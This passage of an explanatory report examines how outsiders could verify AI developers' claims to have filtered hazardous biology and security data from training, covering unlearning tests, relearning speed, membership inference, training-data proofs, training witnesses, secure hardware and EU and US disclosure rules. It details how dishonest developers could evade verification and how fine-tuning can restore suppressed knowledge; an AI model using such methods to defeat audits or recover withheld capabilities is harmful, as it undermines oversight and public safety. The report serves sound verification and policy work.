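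A pair of small models would probably understate the effect of filtering on a larger model, since the effect grew with model size in the experiments with medical text and viral proteins. It would still be better evidence than a comparison with o4-mini. Developers that filter only the later stages can run the comparison with less compute, because both versions can start from the same pretrained model. Maier suggests asking other developers for the kind of comparison that Moonshot published.

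The developer should say how many questions or tasks each test contains and give margins of error, because a single score from about 21 tasks can't show whether a filter had a modest effect or none. The developer should also test harmless neighbouring subjects as well as hazardous ones, and run the tests with and without web search and other tools.

A useful claim would also include the tokens, chip-hours and money needed to bring the filtered model up to the level of its unfiltered version. The developer is in the best position to measure this, because it already has the documents it removed and could train the filtered model on them. It should also estimate how hard it would be for someone else to collect similar documents.

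The computing for such a test is cheap even for a large model. gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. Training it on 305 million tokens, as in the *Deep Ignorance* test, would therefore take

6 × (5.1 × 10⁹) × (305 × 10⁶) = 9.3 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is about eight H100-hours, or $31, at the chip efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for protein models. Training on 10 billion tokens would cost about $1,000. The real cost would be higher, because large models are harder to train efficiently and the new documents might damage the model's reasoning, which the developer would then have to repair. Even if these problems made the larger test a hundred times more expensive, it would cost about 1% as much as training the original model.

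A developer without an unfiltered version of its model could still run this test and report how far the scores rose. A large rise would suggest that the filter had removed important knowledge. If the scores barely changed, the filter may have removed little that mattered, or the scores may not depend on the knowledge it removed.

The developer should also say whether it would have released the model if the filter had made no difference. OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss would still have held, so a reader can treat the filter as an extra precaution. The answer is less clear for Moonshot, because it has not said whether the version that scored 90.5% would have exceeded Moonshot's own threshold. If a release depends on a filter, the developer needs to test the filter at least as thoroughly as OpenAI tested what fine-tuning could do.

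## Whether outsiders can check the claim

A developer could report all of these figures and still be mistaken or dishonest. An outsider has two claims to check: that the model lacks a capability, and that certain data was not used in its training. Anyone can test the first claim on the published weights. The second concerns training that ended before the weights were released, and the developer usually holds the records.

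The claim that a model never saw hazardous material and the claim that it lacks hazardous capabilities can each be true without the other. For example, a developer might train a model on hazardous papers and then remove the knowledge. Whether the model has the capability matters more for safety, but tests can miss a capability that someone later draws out with a better method, so proof that the model never saw the material would still be useful.

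### Hidden or missing knowledge

When a published model scores near chance on WMDP-Bio, the developer may have filtered the training data, or may have trained on unfiltered data and then suppressed the hazardous knowledge. The model may also just be weak. Outsiders can't tell which from the score alone. The difference matters because a small amount of fine-tuning can restore suppressed knowledge.

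Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test for suppressed knowledge. They start with facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and split them at random into two groups. They fine-tune the model on one group and test it on the other. The fine-tuning can't teach the model the second group, so if the model's accuracy on those facts rises sharply, the information must already have been in its weights.

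They also define what complete removal would mean. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let θ be the weights after removal. The information is gone if

I(θ; Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Put simply, if the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the weights would have come out the same apart from chance.

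Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods, which try to erase knowledge from a finished model, to a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the results on 628 questions and tested them on 157 others. Their measure is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on facts the model had learned in pretraining, including on a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Most of the knowledge was therefore still in the model. The rate never falls to zero, because guessing still scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, guessing would count as a recovery rate of 42% (25/60).

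An outsider can't calculate this rate for a filtered model without the unfiltered version, but can check whether accuracy on the held-out facts jumps after fine-tuning. A large jump would be strong evidence that the developer had suppressed the knowledge. If accuracy stays at chance, the knowledge may be absent, or the fine-tuning may have been too weak to uncover it. The test also requires facts that an unfiltered model of that size would have learned, since any model will fail on obscure enough questions.

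Fine-tuning on unrelated material can also show whether a model's knowledge is suppressed or missing, and it requires no hazardous text. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller et al., 2025) tested image classifiers that were supposed to have forgotten certain training images. Fine-tuning on the other images alone raised accuracy on the forgotten ones from about 50% to nearly 100%, while models trained from scratch without those images stayed at 50%. Image classifiers differ greatly from language models, but *Deep Ignorance* found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles made the same distinction in language models.

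### Slow relearning

A third test measures how much hazardous text a model needs before it catches up with an ordinary one. Hidden knowledge usually returns faster than a model can learn it from nothing. Shilov and colleagues measured this on their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models:

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology tokens needed to match an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
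| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects | 92 million |
| Gradient routing, then deleting the chosen part of the network | 92 million |

The unlearned model differs clearly from the filtered ones in how fast it relearns. But the model in the last row relearned as slowly as the strictly filtered model, even though it had trained on the biology articles and the strictly filtered model had not. Slow relearning is therefore evidence that the published weights lack the knowledge, but not of which documents the developer used.

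Relearning speed is imperfect evidence even of what a model knows because, as Deeb and Roger note, it lacks a reliable baseline. Suppose an outsider finds that a new model needs 50 million tokens to reach some target. That is slow for an unlearned model in the table and fast for a filtered one, but the new model differs in size and training, so neither comparison holds. Rosati and colleagues also slowed relearning by changing the form of a model's weights, without removing any knowledge.

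A developer who suppresses hazardous knowledge through long enough fine-tuning might also end up with a model that relearns it no faster than one that never had it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a network on artificial sequences that followed rules at several levels, then fine-tuned it to stop using some of the rules. For a while, the network could relearn most of the suppressed rules much faster than a new network could learn them. After long fine-tuning, that advantage disappeared.

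If a model relearns hazardous material quickly, that counts against the claim that the material was filtered out of its training data, although a model that learned most of the groundwork from harmless text might also relearn quickly.

Outsiders may be able to detect suppression more directly. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that a simple classifier can detect unlearning from a model's output with over 90% accuracy, even when the prompts are unrelated to the erased subject. Unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. Such a classifier could expose a developer who suppressed knowledge and called it filtering, but it might miss unlearning methods unlike those it was trained on. A positive result also would not refute the claim that the data was filtered, because a careful developer might use both filtering and circuit breaking.

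An unfiltered twin, meaning a version of the model trained with the hazardous data left in, would resolve much of this uncertainty. O'Brien and colleagues published theirs, which let Rosati and colleagues retest the filtered model against it. That twin was too weak to be dangerous, but publishing the twin of a highly capable model would undo the benefit of filtering by releasing the capabilities the filter was meant to withhold. Moonshot has a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the security data, but outsiders have only the company's score for it on an unpublished test.

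### Looking for traces of a document

Testing a model's knowledge doesn't show which documents it was trained on. Outsiders usually investigate this with membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular document was in its training data. Models tend to predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text they weren't. Membership inference is difficult because some documents are easier than others for any model to predict.

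In the strongest attacks, the attacker trains reference models, each on a random half of a large collection of documents, so every document is in the training data of some models and not others. The attacker then compares the target model's loss on a document with the losses of both groups and decides which group the target model resembles.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters to test how well these attacks work. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen training document a higher score than a randomly chosen document from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. With 128 reference models and an ordinary training run, the highest AUC was 0.699, for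 a target model with 85 million parameters, and the AUC for the largest target, with about 1 billion, was 0.553. These results are discouraging for outside checks, though they can't be extended to models a hundred times larger because the AUC did not decline steadily with model size.

Attacks that don't use reference models need much less computation, but they are often no better than guessing. Some studies have reported AUCs of around 0.8 for them, but Hayes and colleagues explain that many of those studies used documents written after the model's training as their examples of unseen text. An attack could therefore succeed just by recognising newer writing.

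They found that repetition makes documents easier to detect. The AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when a 44-million-parameter model was trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. They also found that documents used late in training tend to be easier to detect, so a hazardous paper left in the mid-training data might be easier to detect than one left in the early pretraining data.

An outsider could also test many documents together, for example to check whether a developer had trained on a whole collection of virology papers. If the documents were either all in the training data or all out of it, and their scores were independent and followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.553 for one document would rise to about 0.91 for the average of 100. But the test requires reference models trained on similar data, and an outsider doesn't know what the rest of the data was. Training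 128 reference models would also cost over $1 billion if each cost as much as gpt-oss-120b, estimated earlier at $8.4 million.

Even a perfect membership inference result would show only whether a document was in the training data. Deeb and Roger point out that this is different from whether the model knows a fact that the document contains.

### Proof of training data

A developer can make its claim much easier for outsiders to check by keeping the right records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the proof of training data, a protocol by which a developer convinces a verifier of which data produced a given set of weights.

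1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and finding two files with the same hash is practically impossible.

2. The developer combines all the hashes with a random number, r, and hashes the result to get a seed:

   s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

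Here H is the hash function and d₁ to dₙ are the documents. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it trains on the documents.

3. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals. Most developers do this anyway.

4. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier the data, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints.

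5. The verifier recalculates the seed and tests whether each checkpoint could have come from the previous one by training on the declared documents.

The seed prevents a developer from inventing a cleaner dataset after training. Removing even one document from the declared data would change the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of training, so the real checkpoints would no longer match the declared data.

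For the fifth step, the verifier could repeat the whole training run, but that would cost as much as the original. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper signal. Just after a model trains on a document, it predicts that document unusually well, and the effect then fades. They measure it as

memorisation = average loss on held-out documents − loss on this document

The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document. If it doesn't, the checkpoint probably did not come from the declared data. The verifier has to test only about 1% of the documents. This pattern appeared in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and in models with up to 1 billion parameters from Pythia, a public series by EleutherAI. It was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training.

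When something looks suspicious, the verifier retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next and compares the result with the checkpoint the developer supplied. Tiny variations in hardware prevent an exact match, so the verifier calculates

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W is the developer's checkpoint at the end, and Ŵ is the verifier's own result. The bars stand for distance, so the formula compares the disagreement between W and Ŵ with how far the weights moved during the segment. A small error means the declared data explains the change.

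Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of deception:

| What the dishonest developer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joins the records of two training runs to hide data used in the second | A sudden jump in the weights, and no lingering memorisation of the earlier data |
| Invents checkpoints in between to smooth out the jump | The invented checkpoints show no memorisation of their supposed data |
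| Trains on extra data without declaring it | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by retraining |
| Skips some of the declared data | Too little memorisation of the declared documents |

A false filtering claim would most likely be of the third kind, in which the developer declares the filtered collection but also trains on hazardous text. The protocol is weakest against this kind. The memorisation test can't reveal extra documents that the verifier doesn't have. Retraining exposed the deception when the researchers added 5% of computer code to one of 18 segments, but they acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection.

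The amount of hazardous text is probably modest. The biology papers behind WMDP total about 152 million tokens, or 0.03% of the data for a *Deep Ignorance* model. If a developer spread them evenly through training, the extra data in each segment would be about 1/180 of the 5% in the experiment, and the difference might be indistinguishable from hardware variations. But a verifier checking a filtering claim has a good idea of what the missing documents would be. It could run the memorisation test on known hazardous papers and look for a sudden jump at any checkpoint, though Choi and colleagues did not try this.

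The new tests add about 1.3% to the computing used for training, and retraining segments adds more. The verifier needs the developer's data, weights and code, and hardware that can retrain the model. The protocol does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data during training. It therefore couldn't confirm that Moonshot had removed the security tasks from that stage. A developer also has to derive the seed before training, so nobody can apply the full protocol to a model that has already been released.

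### Training witnesses

A newer system records every training step rather than only occasional checkpoints. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a program that runs alongside training and produces a certificate that others can check. For each step, the program records a hash of the data batch and compact fingerprints of the model's state before and after, then signs the entry and links it to the previous one. The fingerprint at the end of one step has to match the one at the start of the next, so nobody can later remove or alter an entry without breaking the chain.

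The developer could still write false entries, for example by recording a harmless batch while training on a hazardous one. To discourage this, the program repeats a random sample of steps, 1% in the main experiments, and checks that the recorded data produces the recorded change. It decides whether to check a step only after the developer has committed to that step's entry, so the developer can't falsify only the entries that won't be checked.

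Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, running on two chips, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. Nobody has tried the system on a model as large as gpt-oss-120b, but a 19% increase in the cost of a training run that expensive would be about $1.6 million, a fifth of the cost of training an unfiltered twin.

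The system detected undeclared data almost every time when the amount was large enough to influence a model and the researchers spread it evenly through training. A developer might do better by concentrating it. If the program repeats each step with probability p, and repeating a false step always exposes it, the chance of missing all of k false steps is

(1 − p)ᵏ

If each training step covered 4 million tokens, a size chosen for illustration, the WMDP papers would fit into 38 steps. Repeating 1% of steps would miss the papers 68% of the time, and repeating 10% would miss them 2% of the time. Even the 1% check might deter a developer with a reputation to lose, because it would carry about a one-in-three chance of exposure.

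The program also hashes every fixed-length sequence of tokens in the training data so that others can search the certificate. Someone with a text can calculate its hashes and look for them in the certificate. Liu and Sharma describe membership queries, which check whether the developer used a text, and exclusion queries, which check that the developer did not. Both work if the developer publishes its data and training method.

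What the certificate can prove is less clear when only the weights are public. Liu and Sharma say it then protects against "inclusion attacks", such as secretly training on test questions. They do not claim protection against "exclusion attacks", in which a developer falsely says that it withheld a text, as it would in a false filtering claim. Yet for the same case they also list a check that test questions are absent from the training data, and the same check would work for a hazardous paper. Until someone resolves this inconsistency, an open-weight developer with private data can't rely on the system to prove that it left something out.

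The certificate also depends on two assumptions. The first, which Liu and Sharma make explicitly, is that the developer can't alter or imitate the fast version of the program, which runs in a deliberately obscured form on the developer's own machines. The second is that the verifier has the model's state at the start of the record. If the developer began recording only at mid-training, a valid certificate wouldn't rule out that the model had learned virology in pretraining. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the record would have to go back to the start of Kimi K3's training.

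### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

Both systems could be more convincing if the verifier didn't have to trust the developer's machines or see its data. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fine-tuning used only examples permitted by a stated policy. The proof would fail if the developer secretly swapped in a forbidden example. A developer would need a very similar proof to support a filtering claim, but this one covers fine-tuning of a small set of added weights, not pretraining.

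The obstacle is the computation needed to produce a proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one such fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Checking the finished proof is quick. If the same ratio applied to pretraining, a proof for gpt-oss-120b would cost over $8 billion. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports far lower overhead for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but its benchmarks used synthetic numbers in place of real training data. Also, according to Xia and colleagues, its proof certifies how well a finished model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses, which doesn't establish what the model was trained on.

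Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Liu and Sharma describe that work as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates cryptographic proof of training as still needing research and development. Another obstacle is commercial, because a proof of training hides the data but not the training method, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes is often a trade secret.

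Secure hardware is much faster. Some chips can isolate a program from the machine's owner and sign a statement of what code ran. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) uses this to record the hash of the input, the code that ran and the hash of the output for each operation on the training data. An auditor can follow these records from the raw data to the finished model. The system slowed training by less than 12%. It was built for organisations that train a model jointly on separate datasets, and the researchers have not shown it working at the scale of a leading language model.

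This approach suits filtering well because a filter is another operation on the data. The records could show that a particular classifier processed the whole collection and that only its output went into training. However, anyone relying on the records has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and attackers have repeatedly extracted secrets from secure hardware. Guo and colleagues designed their system to remain reliable even if the data leaks, but the full design needs changes to the manufacturers' software, so they tested a version with slightly weaker guarantees.

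No such record can show that the filter was effective. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, make a similar point about programs that fetch information from the web. Secure hardware can guarantee which site a weather report came from, but not that the report is accurate.

### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

To prove that a developer used no hazardous material, a verifier needs a complete record of the training data and a way to recognise everything hazardous in it, whereas finding one hazardous document there is enough to prove that the developer used some.

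Hashes solve only the first problem. They match exact text, so a query for a virology paper would miss a translation of it, a summary in a review article or a student's notes. O'Brien and colleagues generated lectures and exam questions from papers to train their classifier. These texts contain many of the same facts as the papers but would share few long runs of tokens with them. Developers also train on text written by other models. If an unfiltered model wrote it, that text could reintroduce some of the removed knowledge without including any of the removed documents.

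A developer could therefore prove that it had excluded every paper on a list and still have trained its model on most of the information in those papers. To find out whether the training data conveys hazardous knowledge, a person or program has to read the data.

Reading a sample is less informative than it sounds. If a verifier reads n randomly chosen documents and finds nothing hazardous, it can be 95% confident that the hazardous share is below about

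3 / n

If a verifier reads 3,000 randomly chosen documents and finds none hazardous, the upper limit on the hazardous share is 1 in 1,000. A collection of 400 million could therefore still contain 400,000 hazardous documents, as many as the earlier hypothetical collection contained before any filtering. To show that fewer than 4,000 remain, the verifier would have to read about 300,000 documents and find none hazardous.

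This would be impractical for people, but a language model could do it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposed that a trusted AI system inspect sensitive data and report only a harmless conclusion, and estimated that this was one to four years away. The inspecting model's errors would still be a problem. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents, people would have to check about 3,000 false alarms, and if it overlooked the same subtle cases as the original filter, the sample would look cleaner than it was.

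### Open data or a trusted auditor

Publishing the data is the simplest way to let others read it. O'Brien and colleagues released their training mixtures, filtering code and models, so other researchers can search for documents the filter missed, measure its errors with their own labels, or train a new model with a different filter. Arc Institute did much the same for Evo 2.

Publishing the training data doesn't prove that the released weights were trained on it. Guo and colleagues point out that repeating the training would be expensive and might produce a different model because of small random variations. Without a proof of training data or something like it, readers are relying on the developer's reputation. That is reasonable when the developer is a research group with little to gain from deception, but less so when it is a company whose release depends on the claim being accepted.

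Few companies are likely to publish their training data. Fear of copyright suits could also deter them from providing training witnesses, because a certificate that lets a biosecurity researcher check the data for a virology paper would also let a novelist check it for a novel.

A list of the documents the filter removed would be the most useful evidence for judging its precision, but also the most dangerous to publish, because people could use it to choose exactly what to retrain the model on. Publishing only hashes of those documents would offer limited protection, because anyone could hash the documents in a public collection and see which ones matched. If both the original collection and the filter are public, anyone could also reproduce the list by running the filter again. A developer filtering for truly dangerous material may therefore have to keep some details of the filter private,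 which makes it harder for outsiders to evaluate.

The alternative is to let an auditor inspect everything confidentially. The auditor could examine samples of the kept and removed documents, test a matching model trained on unfiltered data if one exists, fine-tune the filtered model on the removed material, and publish only the error rates and scores. Choi and colleagues suggest doing this work on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Outside that cluster, the developer would disclose only hashes. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also recommends isolated computers, which would check random samples of records the developer has already committed to. It treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

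Some of the tools for checking the claim exist. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the parties could inspect each other's code. Such a system is attractive because code, unlike a human inspector, can be written to retain only the result it is supposed to report.

An auditor can check only what the developer agrees to show. METR's review of gpt-oss, for example, dealt with OpenAI's fine-tuning tests. If the auditor arrives after training, the developer could also present a cleaner dataset than the one it used. Publishing a single hash of the whole dataset before training would take almost no effort and reveal nothing about the contents. The auditor could then at least confirm that the developer had not changed the dataset since that date.

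## What disclosure rules require

None of the main disclosure rules in the European Union, California or New York requires a developer to publish how much hazardous material it removed from its training data or how much its filter missed. Some would require the developer to disclose that it had filtered the data, and the most demanding would require it to explain the filter's limitations to a regulator. A developer could still let an auditor inspect the data.

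| Rule or commitment | Who gets the information | What it would reveal about a filter for hazardous material |
|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | The public | The main data sources, and any measures against illegal content |
| EU technical documentation | Mainly regulators, on request | A general description of the filtering, and the size of the final dataset |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Regulators, with a summary for the public | How the filter is meant to withstand fine-tuning, and its limitations |
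| California's AB 2013 | The public | Data sources, and whether and why the developer cleaned the data |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Mainly the public | Perhaps that a filter exists |
| White House Accord | An auditor the company hires | Nothing specified |

### The EU's public summary

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement applies to any developer that offers its models in the EU, including developers based elsewhere and developers of open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. The form covers every stage of training, so developers can't leave out documents they used only in mid-training.

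Developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains that supplied the most text, which for a big company means the top 10%. A reader might learn that a developer had scraped a site full of virology papers, but not which papers it kept. Even if the site isn't on the list, the developer could have gotten the papers from a copy elsewhere or from a licensed collection, which developers don't have to name.

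The form has only three size ranges for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Developers report the size after filtering. The *Deep Ignorance* models, trained on 550 billion tokens, would fall in the middle range, and would still fall there if the filter had removed 99% of the data.

A developer that used only part of a large public dataset must describe in general terms how it chose that part. This requirement could cover a filter run over a public web collection, although a phrase such as "quality and safety filtering" might be enough to satisfy it. It would probably not cover cuts to a specialist biology dataset, because a dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used.

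The Commission also asks developers how they removed illegal content, for instance with word lists or classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues used the same tools to filter out hazardous biology, but the Commission's examples of illegal content are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of copyrighted work. Some instructions for making weapons may count as terrorist content. Virology papers are legal, so a developer could give the same answer whether it removed all of them or none.

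The summary reveals so little about hazards because the European Commission designed it mainly to help people exercise their legal rights, especially copyright holders and people whose personal data developers have collected. They need to know what data a developer used, but judging a filter requires knowing what it removed. The Commission also hopes that researchers will use the summaries to study the risks of training data, but it chose to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

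The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly and demand changes. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Office does not check whether specific content was in the training data, so it would not look for the virology papers either.

### What EU regulators can ask for

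Developers must also keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, this documentation must cover how the developer curated its data, and the Act names filtering as an example. Developers can meet the Act's requirements by following a voluntary code of practice, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a form for the documentation.

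The form has an entry for data processing, with a recommended limit of 300 words, which gives the removal of advertisements as an example of filtering. Another entry, with a recommended limit of 400 words, covers methods for detecting unsuitable sources. The examples are again illegal content, intimate images shared without consent, and unlawfully processed personal data, but the list is open-ended, so a developer could describe a biology filter there. The AI Office would learn the size of the final dataset to two significant figures, but the form has no entry for the amount removed or for error rates. It has an entry for evidence of the model's identity, such as a hash of the weights, but none for a hash of the dataset.

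The AI Office must state a legal basis and a purpose for each request, and can ask only for what it strictly needs. It must keep trade secrets confidential. Companies that build products on a model can also get some of the documentation, including the description of data processing.

Many developers of open-weight models don't have to produce this documentation at all. The Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and basic information about the model, unless they pose "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. At the chip efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assumed, the training of gpt-oss-120b took about

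2.1 million H100-hours × 1.21 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour = 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

which is a quarter of the threshold. Unless the Commission designated the model, OpenAI would have to publish the summary for it but could leave out the documentation that covers filtering. Exempting open models is reasonable where outsiders can learn what they need from the weights, but the weights don't show what a filter removed.

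### Filtering as a safety measure

The code's safety chapter applies to developers of models with systemic risk, a group the European Commission describes as a small number of companies. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists data filtering first among its examples of safety measures. The example refers to data that might give a model undesirable tendencies, such as misrepresenting its reasoning, but the wording is broad enough to include hazardous biology.

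Signatories agree that their safety measures will be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model. For an open-weight model, this standard is hard to meet by filtering training data alone, because a retraining run can cost $50.

Signatories also agree to send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it, though the Office may allow a short delay. They must describe every safety measure, explain how it meets the standard and state its limitations. Other parts of the report would also help a regulator to judge a filter:

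- The developer has to describe how the model's training data differs from that of its other models. For gpt-oss, this might have shown whether OpenAI had used the same filter on o4-mini.
- It has to say what foreseeable events would undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. For a filtered model, one such event would be somebody publishing a good collection of the removed documents.
- It has to compare the risk with safety measures in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

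The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires, and can ask for a more detailed description of the safety measures. The public gets at most a summary, without commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken the safeguards. Even the full report doesn't have to include a filter's error rates or a comparison with an unfiltered model, although a regulator could reasonably ask for both.

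The code also gives independent evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safety measures. For a developer in Moonshot's position, that could mean the version trained with the security data, which would let outsiders repeat the comparison. But a developer that has only a filtered model doesn't have to train an unfiltered one, and the access rule exempts models that are no riskier than one already judged safe.

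The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers. One set of questions covered the safety of the most advanced models, and another, sent especially to developers that had not published a training summary, covered copyright and transparency.

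Regulators may therefore learn more about filters from the safety questions than from those about training data, but they have few people to follow up on the answers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), and it might have to examine other subjects besides hazardous training data.

### California and New York

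California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, comes closer than the EU summary requirement to making developers publicly disclose filtering. Developers of generative AI systems must post a high-level summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose. The law has no exemption for open-source models.

A developer that removed hazardous biology to make its model safer would have to disclose that it had modified the data and why. OpenAI's one sentence about gpt-oss would probably satisfy this requirement. Developers may give the size of their datasets in general ranges, and they don't have to say how much they removed or how accurate the filtering was. Most of the other required disclosures concern ownership, copyright and personal information. The law also doesn't provide for anyone to inspect the data,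 so readers have to take the summary on trust.

SB 53, a separate California law that took effect on the same day, covers catastrophic risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model of this size, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety.

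A company that relied on a filter might describe it in these documents, but the law doesn't mention filtering. Its computing threshold is also about 40 times the estimate for gpt-oss-120b, so a similar model released today would not need a report.

SB 53 could still matter for filtering claims because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have filtered hazardous biology data from its training set could face a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives companies a reason to be honest but also to be vague, since "we filtered the data for harmful content" is much harder to prove false than "we removed 95% of hazardous documents".

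New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows SB 53 closely and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Developers could send that office confidential details about their filters, but the Act doesn't specifically require them to.

### The White House Accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

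*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

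None of these five commitments mentions training data, and the auditors have no deadline. Auditors will probably see only the data each company agrees to show them. They could review a company's safety procedures without reading any of its training data.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. The company Desai runs sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair when companies choose and pay their own auditors. The White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. For now, the accord does not cover filtering claims from companies that did not sign it, including Moonshot.

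### What developers disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had changed both the criteria and the set of companies, so not all of the drop reflects greater secrecy. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

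Scores on the index ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, which shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But even a high score is little evidence that a filter works. In the first edition, in 2023, developers could earn credit for describing any filters they used to remove harmful content, without measuring what those filters missed. The index also concentrates on each company's flagship model, which may not be the one whose weights the company publishes.

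### Why developers keep quiet

Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, said in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) that large companies have the resources to filter their data, but "who knows if they do it." Biderman said these companies avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and copyright risk.

Competition is a good reason to keep some details private. Developers put much of their effort into choosing and mixing data, and a rival could copy a detailed description. But knowing that a filter removed 3% of documents and caught 95% of the hazardous ones would do very little to help a rival build a better model.

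The copyright risk also depends on what the developer discloses. A list of training documents could give authors evidence for a lawsuit. So could a list of removed documents, which would show that the developer had copied them even if it never trained on them. Error rates and totals don't identify anyone's work.

Safety is also a reason for secrecy, since a list of removed documents would help people retrain the model on them. A detailed word list or classifier could help people find similar documents. Summary figures are much less dangerous, although if the filter's recall is very low on one subject, people might learn where to probe the model.

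Biderman scorned another explanation, attributed mainly to OpenAI, that training datasets are too large for anyone to know what is in them. A developer can't easily say this and also claim to have filtered its data, because filtering means running a program over every document. O'Brien and colleagues did this with little extra compute. The program won't identify everything in the data, but it can count the documents it removed.

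### Telling a regulator instead
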